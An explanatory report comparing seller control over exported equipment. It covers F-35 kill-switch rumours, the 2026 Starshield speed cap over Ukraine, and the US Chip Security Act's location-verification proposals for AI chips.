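# Kill-switch disputes over exported weapons and AI chips

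## How a seller can restrict equipment after export

Exporters of complex equipment often keep some power over it after the sale. A fighter aircraft needs parts and software from its maker for decades, and a satellite terminal does not work without the satellites. In 2025, European and Canadian politicians asked whether this power extended to disabling the F-35, the American stealth fighter that their air forces had bought or ordered. Chinese regulators asked the same about the H20, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

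In *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble*, the Canadian newsletter writer Bo Kauffmann (2026) compared Canada's F-35 purchase with the limits that Ukrainian drone crews faced on American satellite service in October 2026. Kauffmann saw no established evidence of a remote kill switch in the aircraft, and placed the danger in interrupted parts, software and technical help. Kauffmann came close to linking the weapons and AI chip disputes but did not discuss chips. This report extends the comparison to chips, which works only if "kill switch" is defined narrowly, because people use the phrase for several different powers.

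### Four kinds of control

A kill switch, strictly, is a built-in feature that lets someone other than the owner disable equipment by remote command. In 2022, for example, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery from a dealership in occupied Melitopol and moved some of it as far as Chechnya, where it would not start because the Ukrainian side had locked it remotely. A seller can disclose a kill switch to buyers. A backdoor, by contrast, is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal access controls, and someone could use it to steal data as well as to send a shutdown command.

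An operating licence is a digital permission that a chip needs in order to run and that its issuer can decline to renew. Subscription software works in a similar way, since the program no longer opens after the expiry date if the customer stops paying. Unlike a kill switch, which the seller must activate, an operating licence stops the equipment unless the seller renews it. An owner who wants to escape the seller's control can block a remote command by unplugging the network cable, but this does not prevent the licence from expiring.

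A seller can also withdraw support, which requires no special mechanism. The equipment still works at first but eventually becomes unusable. How quickly this happens depends on what the seller withholds. Spare parts may take months to run out, while a live data feed stops as soon as someone closes it. Among weapons, the usual example is the F-35, which depends on American software, data and parts.

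Finally, a seller may remotely limit one function and leave the rest alone. Mobile carriers do this to customers who use up their monthly data. The phone still makes calls, but video becomes unwatchable. A limit is harder to attribute than a shutdown, because the equipment still works and a network fault could look much the same.

Location verification means checking that an exported chip is where its owner says it is. Unlike these methods, it provides information but does not restrict the chip. A tracker in a hire car can show the hire company that the car has crossed a border, but it doesn't stop the engine. The company can then lock the car if it has a way to do so; if not, it can still call the police or refuse the next booking. Much of the argument over AI chips is about whether a seller that can locate its chips will sooner or later want to be able to disable them.

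### AI chips and export controls

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that data centres use to train and run AI models. It performs many simple calculations at once, and training a leading model takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. The US government restricts sales of the most capable chips to China, arguing that they could help the Chinese military and security services. Another reason for the restrictions is that many in Washington want to keep an American lead in AI.

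The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers US export controls on AI chips. It decides which chips need an export licence, for which countries and buyers, and penalises companies that break the rules. BIS introduced its first broad limits on AI chips for China in October 2022 and has revised them several times since. An export licence, unlike an operating licence, is only a legal permission to ship. It has no technical effect on the chip, which will run once plugged in even if the export paperwork was false.

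That leaves room for diversion, which means moving a controlled product to a country or user that its export licence does not allow. For example, a trading company in a third country might buy servers lawfully and then send them on to China. BIS prohibits this, but it may never learn that it has happened. Location verification is a proposed way to detect diversion. Giving BIS or Nvidia the power to disable a diverted chip would go further.

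### The suspension of March 2025

No government is known to have remotely shut down an exported AI chip, so evidence of how the United States uses its control over equipment abroad has to come from other cases, two of which involve Ukraine.

President Donald Trump paused American military aid to Ukraine, including weapons already on their way, on 3 March 2025, three days after he and President Volodymyr Zelensky argued on camera in the Oval Office. On 5 March, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) describes the intelligence cut-off as part of a White House attempt to force progress in peace talks. The United States lifted both pauses on 11 March, after Ukraine agreed at talks in Jeddah to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

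This was only a withdrawal of support. A HIMARS rocket launcher, for instance, can still fire without American intelligence, but its crew has to find the coordinates of distant targets another way.

The report that most alarmed other buyers concerned the F-16, an older American fighter that European countries had given to Ukraine. Ukraine's F-16s carry equipment that jams enemy radar. Russian crews change their radar signals, so the equipment needs an up-to-date library of those signals to jam them well. In 2024, a US Air Force squadron said it had helped to reprogram the jammers for Ukraine's aircraft. Forbes reported during the suspension that Washington had stopped this support. It described a loss of updates, not a command that switched the jammers off. The suspension lasted eight days, and a jammer with a week-old library works nearly as well as one with a current library. After a year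 without updates, the jammers would have been much less effective, and an air force with F-35s on order could easily imagine losing support for that long.

Intelligence sharing became an issue again in October 2026. Cook reports that Ukraine said it had not received vital American intelligence on incoming ballistic missiles for several days, and that the United States denied withholding it. In March 2025, by contrast, the CIA director had confirmed on television that intelligence sharing was paused.

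### Starshield, October 2026

Starshield is the military-grade version of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. It uses the same low-orbit satellites and adds encryption and other security measures for government customers, according to an Associated Press explainer, Daily Herald's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine’s forces* (2026). Ukraine gets access through a contract with the US government, not with SpaceX alone. That contract expires in 2027, and a senior Ukrainian diplomat said in November that Kyiv was urgently seeking talks on a new one, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026). The arrangement therefore somewhat resembles a lapsing licence, though the time limit is set by a contract rather than built into a chip.

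Elon Musk may also have set a precedent in late September 2022, when he reportedly ordered an engineer to cut Starlink over Russian-held areas during a Ukrainian offensive. Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia* attributes this to a Reuters report citing three people. SpaceX called the reporting "inaccurate" but did not say which parts were wrong, according to an account carried by 2LT International News.

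On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian units found that Starshield terminals lost their connection on anything moving fast. A person in Ukraine's Defence Ministry told Reuters that the terminals worked in motion again a day later, but only up to 160 km/h (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). Yevhen Karas, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, told the AP that the shutdown lasted only one day but caused his unit to lose drones and fail some missions.

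The cap severely affected interceptor drones, small aircraft that an operator steers into an incoming attack drone. Many rely on Starshield for their link to the operator. Russia's propeller-driven Shahed drones cruise at around 180 km/h, and the newer jet-powered ones fly much faster, with the Geran-5 reaching up to 600 km/h, according to Katola (2026), in *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*. An interceptor that loses its connection at 160 km/h cannot keep up with either type. Cook reports that the cap roughly halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones. He also reports that Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, twelve times the August figure.

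Who imposed the limit? The answers contradict one another, sometimes within the same government.

Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, and that Defense Department leaders received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed. They did not say who in the White House had made the decision. A senior Ukrainian official separately told Reuters that American officials had described it to Kyiv as a White House decision. The timing made this plausible, since Trump was then pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Musk also attributed such decisions to the government, writing on 15 October that it owns and controls Starshield systems, so the military or the president decides any limit on speed or usage.

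A senior US official denied only that the president had ever made such a request, and the White House did not answer when Reuters asked whether someone else there had. The White House also blamed the disruption on a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Zelensky rejected that explanation and called the slowdown a matter of political will.

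Within a week, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*, published on 20 October, gave a rival account. It cited people familiar with the matter, who said that a decision by Musk led to the restrictions. By then, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given an account compatible with this. ForUA's *США не обмежували роботу Starshield в Україні* (2026) quotes him in Ukrainian as saying that his side had issued no orders, that the service came with terms that users must follow, and that Starlink had the right to make such decisions. Musk, however, had said that the decision lay with the Pentagon or the president.

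Arhirova (2026) collected the statements for the AP in *'It wasn’t me, and I don’t think it was Elon'*. Trump first doubted that Musk was responsible. On 22 October he declined to say whether he had asked for the cap to be removed, but added, "I guess the bottom line, he put it back." Vice President JD Vance defended Musk as the head of a private corporation and hinted at coordination between Musk and the White House. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied any involvement by the administration. A European official said the same day that the cap was still at about 160 km/h and that Ukraine had received no clear official explanation of who had ordered it or why.

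Every on-the-record statement about Starshield from the American side was a denial or a referral to someone else. The two accounts that assign blame, one to the White House and one to Musk, both rely on anonymous sources. Both could be true, since somebody in the White House may have asked and Musk may have agreed. That would also fit Vance's hint, but the public evidence does not establish it.

Musk's position was that the government sets the limits on Starshield, and Hegseth's was that the company may, but both assumed that someone can set them. This doesn't require a secret mechanism in the terminals. A Starshield terminal works only through SpaceX's network, so whoever runs the network can decide the terms on which it connects. Because this kind of remote limit depends on the buyer needing a service, the case is a poor precedent for devices that work without their seller's network. An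 AI chip in a Chinese data centre, for example, can run without Nvidia's permission unless someone builds in a requirement for it.

Ukraine said on 24 October that its Starlink access was back after more than a week of disruption (Cirrone, 2026, *Ukraine regains critical Starlink service after restrictions disrupt drone operations*). By 12 November Zelensky was saying that someone had throttled the system again, this time while Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner were meeting Vladimir Putin (Ravid, 2026, *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*). A Ukrainian official claimed that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of the new cap. SpaceX answered, "There has been no change" (quoted in Katola), and the Pentagon had offered no explanation. Zelensky said that SpaceX had blamed any connection problems on "some kind of technical issue", and that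 he did not believe that explanation.

In late November, a senior member of the Ukrainian military said that the cap applied only over Russian-occupied Ukrainian territory and called it a political decision (Myronyshena, 2026, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*). Another military source said that it had caused very heavy losses of medium-range strike drones on some missions and forced commanders to cancel others. If the description of where the cap applied is right, a technical fault is unlikely, because faults do not usually follow a front line. It would also mean that the network used each terminal's location to trigger the cap, combining two separate powers, locating equipment and limiting what it does.

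As of 2 December, the cap on Starshield was still in force over occupied territory, and nobody had publicly accepted responsibility. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* that Musk says he restricted only Starlink, the civilian service, and that NATO cannot tell who capped Starshield. Musk had earlier accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms by using it for lethal attacks, and said he had closed this "loophole". If he restricted nothing else, either someone in the US government limited Starshield or the change to Starlink also affected the military terminals. After seven weeks, Ukraine, which depends on the system every night, still could not find out which had happened.

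## The dispute over an F-35 kill switch

Rumours that the United States could remotely disable its customers' F-35s were circulating before the suspension of aid to Ukraine that made them famous. The Belgian newspaper La Libre printed one version on 26 January 2025, five weeks before the suspension. Meulders (2025), in *Arrêtons d'être les valets des États-Unis* ("Let's stop being America's lackeys"), imagined a day in 2027 when Trump seizes Greenland by force. Europe sends troops, but Belgian pilots cannot take off in their new F-35s because someone in the United States has neutralised the aircraft. Meulders then quoted Xavier Tytelman, a former airman and defence specialist, who said that the Americans need only disconnect a jet from its maintenance and flight-planning software for three days to stop it flying, which would not require a secret command.

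By early March newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain were running the story. In Germany it spread through the tabloid Bild. Joachim Schranzhofer, head of communications at the German arms company Hensoldt, told Bild that the switch was "more than just a rumour" but did not explain what he meant (Watling, 2025, *Do US F-35 jets have a ‘kill switch’?*). He added that Washington could ground the jets much more easily by blocking access to software it controls. Wolfgang Ischinger, a former diplomat who heads the Munich Security Conference's foundation, suggested that Germany might cancel its order if it had to fear being treated like Ukraine. Ingo Gädechens, a Christian Democrat politician and former soldier, said that a country spending so much on a weapon must be able to decide how to use it. Ischinger and Gädechens were worried about American control in general, whether or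 not a hidden switch existed.

### What the denials cover

Belgium responded first. On 5 March its chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, told La Dernière Heure, "We have no indication that this is possible." He said that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft" and that the programme relies on spare parts circulating between user countries. Five days later the defence minister, Theo Francken, called the idea of a White House button an "urban legend", according to The Brussels Times' *French cry ‘betrayal’ over Belgium’s decision to buy American*. Vansina's statement was more careful, but having no indication of a switch does not mean that Belgium had looked for one, and the country had not yet received its first jet at home.

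On 7 March the Swiss defence ministry disputed a report by the media group CH-Media and ruled out any "remote control" or "blocking" of the F-35A through outside interference with its electronics. It also said that Switzerland needs nobody's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. The ministry said that Switzerland decides for itself whether to upgrade the software of its AMRAAM air-to-air missiles, and that the missiles keep working without the upgrade, but it did not make the same claim for the F-35's software. It said that the jet processes its sensor data on board and can fight effectively without a data link or satellite navigation. But it did not mention the American computer network that supports the aircraft or estimate how long the jets could fly without American parts. It conceded that Switzerland would have to develop its weapons entirely at home to be fully independent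 of foreign makers, which it called unrealistic.

Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, mostly passed these statements on. *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*, on the company's website, is a repost of the Swiss ministry's own text. The company also emailed journalists on 8 March to point them to the Swiss and Belgian rebuttals, according to *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, Joseph Trevithick's article for The War Zone (TWZ), an American defence news site. This is weak evidence, because Lockheed Martin knows what is in the aircraft and was citing two customers who would largely have to take its word for it.

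The F-35 Joint Program Office (JPO) is the Pentagon body that manages the aircraft for every country flying it. "There is no kill switch," it said on 18 March, in a statement quoted in a press article that Lockheed Martin hosts on its site. The JPO added that "well-established agreements" ensure that all operators can sustain and operate their aircraft. It had used the same sentence about a week earlier, when TWZ asked how the United States would disconnect a country from the programme. The JPO did not describe a procedure for this or say what would happen to the agreements if a president wanted to suspend them. No public evidence contradicts its denial that the aircraft has a built-in remote command. On whether Washington could stop parts, data or network access, the JPO offered only a promise of continued support.

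### What the jet needs from the United States

Ground crews and mission planners use a computer network to track maintenance, order parts, receive software and load each mission plan onto the aircraft. The Pentagon is replacing the original network, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), but had not finished by February 2026. Most of the key infrastructure is outside the customers' countries and under American management, as David Cenciotti explains in The Aviationist's *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026).

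If Washington cut off a country's access, its crews would lose all of these functions at once. The jets could still take off, because an F-35 does not depend on a live connection as a Starshield terminal does. How long they could keep flying is much less clear. Tytelman's figure of three days is a rare estimate, and Meulders printed it without supporting detail. Trevithick expects a disconnected fleet to become unusable "quickly" but doesn't give a number of days, while Cenciotti expects a gradual loss of capability.

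Restoring the network would not solve the shortage of spare parts. Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney, which makes the engine, hold key technical data and so decide much of what customers may repair themselves. Many of the electronic units are sealed, and customers have to send them to designated facilities. The stealth coating needs specialised equipment. An air force without new supplies would use up its stock and then strip some jets to keep others flying. How quickly its fleet declined would depend on how many spares it started with. Few customers are likely to have a large reserve, since parts shortages make it hard even for the US military to keep its F-35s available.

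After the United States stopped supplying parts in 1979, Iran kept some of its American F-14 fighters flying for decades by smuggling parts and stripping other jets. Trevithick doubts that smuggling would work for the F-35, because even its smallest components have very fine tolerances and the United States tracks them closely.

Software updates matter less in the short term, because a jet that stopped receiving them would keep the functions it already had. Over the years, though, it would miss security fixes and new weapons. Lockheed Martin controls the code. The aircraft's design is classified, but Cenciotti infers from standard military practice that it probably accepts only software with a valid cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

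Mission data files go out of date faster. They hold the threat and target data that let an F-35 recognise what its sensors detect, such as the radar of a particular air defence battery. Planners also use the data to plot what pilots call the "blue line", the route into enemy territory that gives the aircraft the best chance of avoiding detection. A US Air Force unit, the F-35 Partner Support Complex, programs and tests the files for foreign customers, including Norway, Japan and Belgium. The customers pay all of the unit's costs, but US policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States. Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory, but the United States finally refused in 2009, according to the defence writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ.

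A squadron that lost access to the complex would still have its last set of files. Like the jammer libraries on Ukraine's F-16s, these would go out of date as the enemy changed its radars, and the pilot's risk of being shot down would rise.

Withdrawing support could come closer to switching the jets off if Washington interfered with the American-managed network that supplies their software and data. TWZ has warned in the past that hackers could use this network to feed in false information or disrupt operations. Trevithick raises the possibility that Washington could do the same, but does not know whether it is feasible. He notes that it would breach contracts and might endanger the rest of the world's F-35s. Cenciotti says outright that nobody can abruptly switch the aircraft off remotely. That is a strong claim about a classified design, and it is safer to say that nobody has publicly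 shown a way to do it.

### Is the F-35 a special case?

Trevithick and Tyler Rogoway, TWZ's editor-in-chief, argue that Washington doesn't need a kill switch. If it stopped supporting a country's jets, most would soon be grounded and the rest would be much easier to shoot down. "The more advanced the faster the degradation," Rogoway wrote of exported weapons in general.

Their precedent is Turkey, which the United States expelled from the F-35 programme in 2019, mainly for buying Russian S-400 air defence missiles. Washington blocked the delivery of jets and parts that Turkey had already paid for, and Turkish companies lost their place in the supply chain. The case shows that Washington will cut off a paying partner, but not how quickly a working fleet would deteriorate, because the Turkish air force never took delivery of its jets.

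Defenders of the F-35 reply that every buyer of advanced aircraft depends on the manufacturer. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, accepts that the dependence is real, but wrote that mission data and ALIS/ODIN are not the "main problem" for any European country that also relies on the United States for targeting, long-range communications, surveillance and munitions. Complete independence would probably take "a decade of vast investment", he said in The Telegraph's *If there is a ‘kill switch’ in the F-35* (2025). Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer, added that some of the dependence is mutual, because British industry is embedded in American programmes. He gave the example of BAE Systems, which earned 42% of its revenue in the United States in 2023 and 26% in Britain. But those American sales also give BAE a lot to lose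 in a quarrel with Washington.

Bronk's point is a good argument against expecting a different jet to make Europe independent, but it is weaker as reassurance about the F-35, because buyers can be dependent to very different degrees. Israel, the clearest example, negotiated the right to operate its F-35s outside ALIS/ODIN, install its own software and carry out major maintenance itself. No other buyer is known to have obtained such terms. But Israel still gets spare parts from abroad, and the US Air Force lists it among the countries that fund the Partner Support Complex.

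Other customers have settled for less. Italy and the Netherlands, among others, have worked on filters or firewalls that limit what their jets' support systems share with the United States. These protect national data but do nothing to secure the supply of parts.

In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested a more drastic remedy on a podcast of the Dutch station BNR Nieuwsradio: "You can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone." The quotation is a machine translation given in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* (Trevithick, 2026). Jailbreaking a phone means removing the maker's restrictions so that it will run unapproved software. Tuinman gave no details, and said the F-35 would remain better than other fighters even without updates.

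Two members of the Dutch parliament, Boon and Wilders, demanded an explanation. Tuinman's successor, Boswijk, replied on 17 March in *Beantwoording schriftelijke vragen van de leden Boon en Wilders* (Boswijk, 2026). The government's written answer confirms that Tuinman made the remark, but Boswijk wrote that Tuinman had been responding to a question about a very unlikely and undesirable situation and had not called for breaking the F-35 agreements. Boswijk did not say whether jailbreaking is possible and declined to speculate about how a halt in American parts or maintenance would affect the Netherlands.

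Jailbreaking an F-35 is probably not practical. A country would need to get past the signature checks and then write, test and distribute its own software. Cenciotti thinks this would require the signing keys and a replacement for much of the American support system. Trevithick objects that a country with hacked software would still need spare parts. Washington might well respond to a jailbreak by cutting off any remaining support.

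### What buyers did

Portugal, which had not ordered the F-35, reacted first. On 13 March 2025 its defence minister, Nuno Melo, said that the United States might impose "limitations in use, maintenance, components". This is the clearest case of a government holding back for fear of American control, and Melo mostly described a loss of support. In August Spain, which had not ordered the F-35 either, dropped it from consideration in favour of two European options, the Eurofighter and an aircraft still in development. The United Arab Emirates had already suspended its purchase of 50 F-35s in 2021, and an official there cited "sovereign operational restrictions" along with technical requirements and cost.

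Countries with firm orders mostly kept them. Belgium, whose officials had dismissed the rumour, decided in the summer of 2025 to add 11 jets to the 34 it had already bought. Germany is going ahead with its order for 35, and the first should reach Büchel air base in the third quarter of 2027, according to Janes. Their roles include carrying American nuclear bombs under NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement. The United States keeps custody of those bombs until just before their use, so Germany would need American consent for that mission whatever aircraft it flew.

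Switzerland's dispute with Washington was about money. In June 2025 the Swiss government insisted that it had agreed a fixed price for 36 F-35s, and it remained committed to buying them, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Defence's *Air2030* (2025). National Security Journal's *Switzerland’s F-35 Fighter Cut Has a Message for Europe* reports that it has since reduced the order.

Commercial interests also played a part. A labour representative at Airbus's German defence business, a competitor of Lockheed Martin, urged Berlin to cancel its order. French President Emmanuel Macron said that Europe should offer F-35 buyers the French Rafale instead. The press article on Lockheed Martin's site attributes the unease mainly to the political and economic uncertainty that Trump had created, and calls the rumour "additional cover" for allies to voice their doubts. That explanation favours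 Lockheed, but Neuman (2025), in *Trump's handling of Ukraine and tariffs...*, gave much the same one for NPR.

Canada has still not decided whether to buy all 88 of the F-35As it agreed to buy in January 2023. Prime Minister Mark Carney ordered a review on 14 March 2025, soon after taking office, while Trump was threatening tariffs and suggesting that Canada should become the 51st American state. The government expected to finish the review that year. By October 2026 it had committed to only 16 jets and had no deadline for deciding on the other 72, according to *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets* (Buckby, 2026).

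Canada is preparing to fly the F-35s it has paid for. In early October, Defence Minister David McGuinty announced a $4 billion F-35 transition project (Cosh, *David McGuinty Announces $4 Billion For F-35 Transition Project*, 2026). The air force received its first two jets later that month at a base in Arizona. On 29 October, McGuinty said the government was still reviewing the purchase and would take all the time it needed (The Canadian Press, *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase...*, 2026). The review was still open in mid-November.

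The alternative to the F-35 is the Gripen E, which the Swedish company Saab is offering to build in Canada if Ottawa orders at least 40. Saab first promised 6,000 jobs, and the figure has since risen to as many as 10,000, according to *Sorry, F-35* (Buckby, 2026). *Canada Weighs Gripen* (Teige, 2026) reports that Saab named three Canadian companies as partners on 27 October. Industry sources said in June that Ottawa was considering a mixed fleet of both aircraft that could exceed 88 jets, according to *Ottawa eying larger fighter jet fleet of F-35s and Gripens* (Charron, 2026).

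Canadian officials' public reasons are mostly economic. McGuinty mentioned industrial benefits and the new autonomous aircraft that can fly beside fighters. Stephen Fuhr, the procurement secretary and a former fighter pilot, has called the F-35 unaffordable. Saab is also offering Canada more control. In July, it and the Canadian training company CAE said that critical operational and mission-systems information would stay in Canada under Canadian control, according to Ritchie (2026), in *Saab says pilot training will take place in Canada*. That addresses the worry about mission data files, but Canada would still depend partly on the United States, because the Gripen E uses an American engine, the General Electric F414, and the United States controls exports of the engine and its parts.

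## The Chip Security Act and checking where AI chips are

An AI chip needs much less support from its maker than an F-35 does. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy pointed out in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) that export officials have no accurate and reliable way to learn where a chip ends up once it is abroad.

The Chip Security Act is a bill to close that gap. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced S. 1705 on 8 May 2025. A week later, Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a group that introduced the House version, H.R. 3447. Supporters argue that BIS needs technology to keep up with smuggling. *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), by the lobbying group FDD Action, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025.

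### What the bill requires

The U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced in the Senate, covers the advanced chips that already need export licences and the computers that contain them. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification on every such product before it goes abroad. The same rule would apply before anyone moves a product between foreign countries or transfers it to a new user within one. The rule would not cover a chip already in a foreign data centre until someone moved it to another country or transferred it to a new user.

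Exporters would also have to report promptly to BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. Commerce could itself check ownership and location, and keep a record of where each product is and who uses it.

Congress has since loosened the bill. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), posted by the House Rules Committee, extended the 180-day period to one year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". Under the new wording, an inspector's visit can secure a chip without anything being added to it.

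The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The committee's text keeps the one-year deadline. It requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", and accepts on-site audits as one such mechanism.

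Laiba Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes these passages in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) and objects that the deadlines are too long for a fast-moving technology. Rehman also points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, whereas good nuclear inspections are. Both complaints are fair, although Commerce could act before the deadlines.

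Huizenga offered a more detailed version in June as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Commerce would have 210 days to recommend mechanisms to Congress, 270 to propose regulations and a year to finalise them. The amendment covers only products meant for data centres and excludes ordinary central processors and network switches. Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others Commerce adds. Commerce could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

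This version weakens the reporting duty. Commerce "may" require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a destination of concern, after allowing reasonable time for checks and repairs. This version also drops the 2025 text's explicit requirement that exporters report a chip in the hands of the wrong user.

### Whether any version allows a kill switch

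No version of the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch, but the 2025 text told Commerce to study additional mechanisms within a year of enactment, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, took this to mean either degrading a chip's performance or a kill switch. That is a natural reading, since it is hard to think of another change worth making to a smuggled chip.

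Under the clause, if Commerce studied these mechanisms and judged any of them appropriate, it would have had to require them on new exports within two years, without another vote in Congress. So a buyer who read the 2025 bill had some reason to worry about a kill switch, even though the bill immediately required only location checks.

The 2026 versions moved away from this. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), a summary of the committee's text from the day before the vote, describes a rule that the mechanisms must not affect how a chip functions. Huizenga's June amendment drops modifying functionality from its list of things to study. It adds that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a device stop or limit itself outside a set area, much as the Starshield cap reportedly did over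 occupied Ukraine. The amendment also rules out ordering physical hardware changes for location checks.

This clause means that the law does not order Commerce to demand kill switches. It does not prohibit Commerce from demanding them under its other export control powers, which the next few lines of the amendment preserve, and it does not stop a manufacturer from adding one by choice. *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund that supports the bill, therefore overstates the clause when it says that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Commerce could also require later "enhancements" that prevent unauthorised use, and lawyers could argue about how far that power reaches. Still, a company could comply with the June text without building anything that stops a chip.

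### Status in December 2026

The bill is not yet law. Its sponsors have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga prepared an amendment in August 2025 for that year's NDAA. The chip bill got further in July 2026, when it went into a package of changes to the Senate's NDAA along with two other bills on chip exports, according to a news report that the Office of Sen. Jim Banks reposted as *Tech* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington said it firmly rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the bill, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

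Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last the three bills needed to join the package and that lawmakers expected to release the text within days. Another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, had looked like it might be included in 2025 before Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to remove it. If the Chip Security Act is dropped this time, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January.

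Faisal says the chip part of the package would require location tracking or inventory monitoring, which resembles the June amendment. Whether the final text keeps the clause on kill switches will matter more to foreign buyers than most other details.

Supporters also present the bill as a way to sell more chips. The 2025 text opens with the argument that detecting smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more partners. A licensing official who fears that a Malaysian company will resell its servers to China might well approve a bigger order if someone could check on the servers later. But this passage is a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force. The later sections only ask Commerce to recommend looser rules for chips with the mechanisms, without obliging it to adopt them. Buyers in China would gain little, since another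 bill in the same package would ban sales there of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

### Three ways to check a chip's location

The simplest method is inspection, in which someone visits the data centre and compares the chips' serial numbers with the export records. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund recommend it for isolated data centres because it works even where the chips have no internet connection. However, inspection is slow and shows only where the chips were on the day of the visit.

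The second method is attestation, in which a company vouches for its own chips. Under the June amendment, the company would have to be headquartered in the United States, belong to a company that is, or satisfy Commerce that it is reliable. An American company would also have to certify that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Attestation suits a large American cloud provider with its own data centers in Malaysia, but it is much less useful for chips sold outright to a local company unknown to US officials. Those chips are presumably more likely to be diverted.

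Supporters and critics disagree about who would choose between these methods. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) praises the bill for leaving the choice to companies. Rehman says Commerce would choose. The June amendment supports Rehman's reading, because it lets Commerce require different mechanisms for different regions and companies.

Signal timing is the most technical method. It relies on a landmark server, a trusted computer whose position the checker knows. The server sends a short message to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic signature that identifies it. The server measures how long the exchange took. Since the signal had to travel there and back,

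distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

Suppose an export licence places a chip in Malaysia, an example the researcher Grunewald uses in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and the nearest landmark server is in Singapore. Signals travel through cable at about 200 km per ms, so if the reply takes 4 ms, the chip is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km away. That circle includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra but nowhere in China. For a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, the round trip would take at least 38 ms. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum it would take about 25 ms, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact speed in the cable.

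If a chip takes 40 ms to reply, it could be anywhere within 4,000 km of the server, an area that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai. Busy networks and roundabout cable routes can slow a reply from a nearby chip, but nothing can make a distant chip reply faster than the distance allows. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore treats a quick reply as showing that a chip is near the server, but does not treat a slow reply as showing that it is far away. Dorsey argues that a chip that could be anywhere in too large an area would at least look suspicious. That could reasonably justify an inspection, but a penalty would need better evidence.

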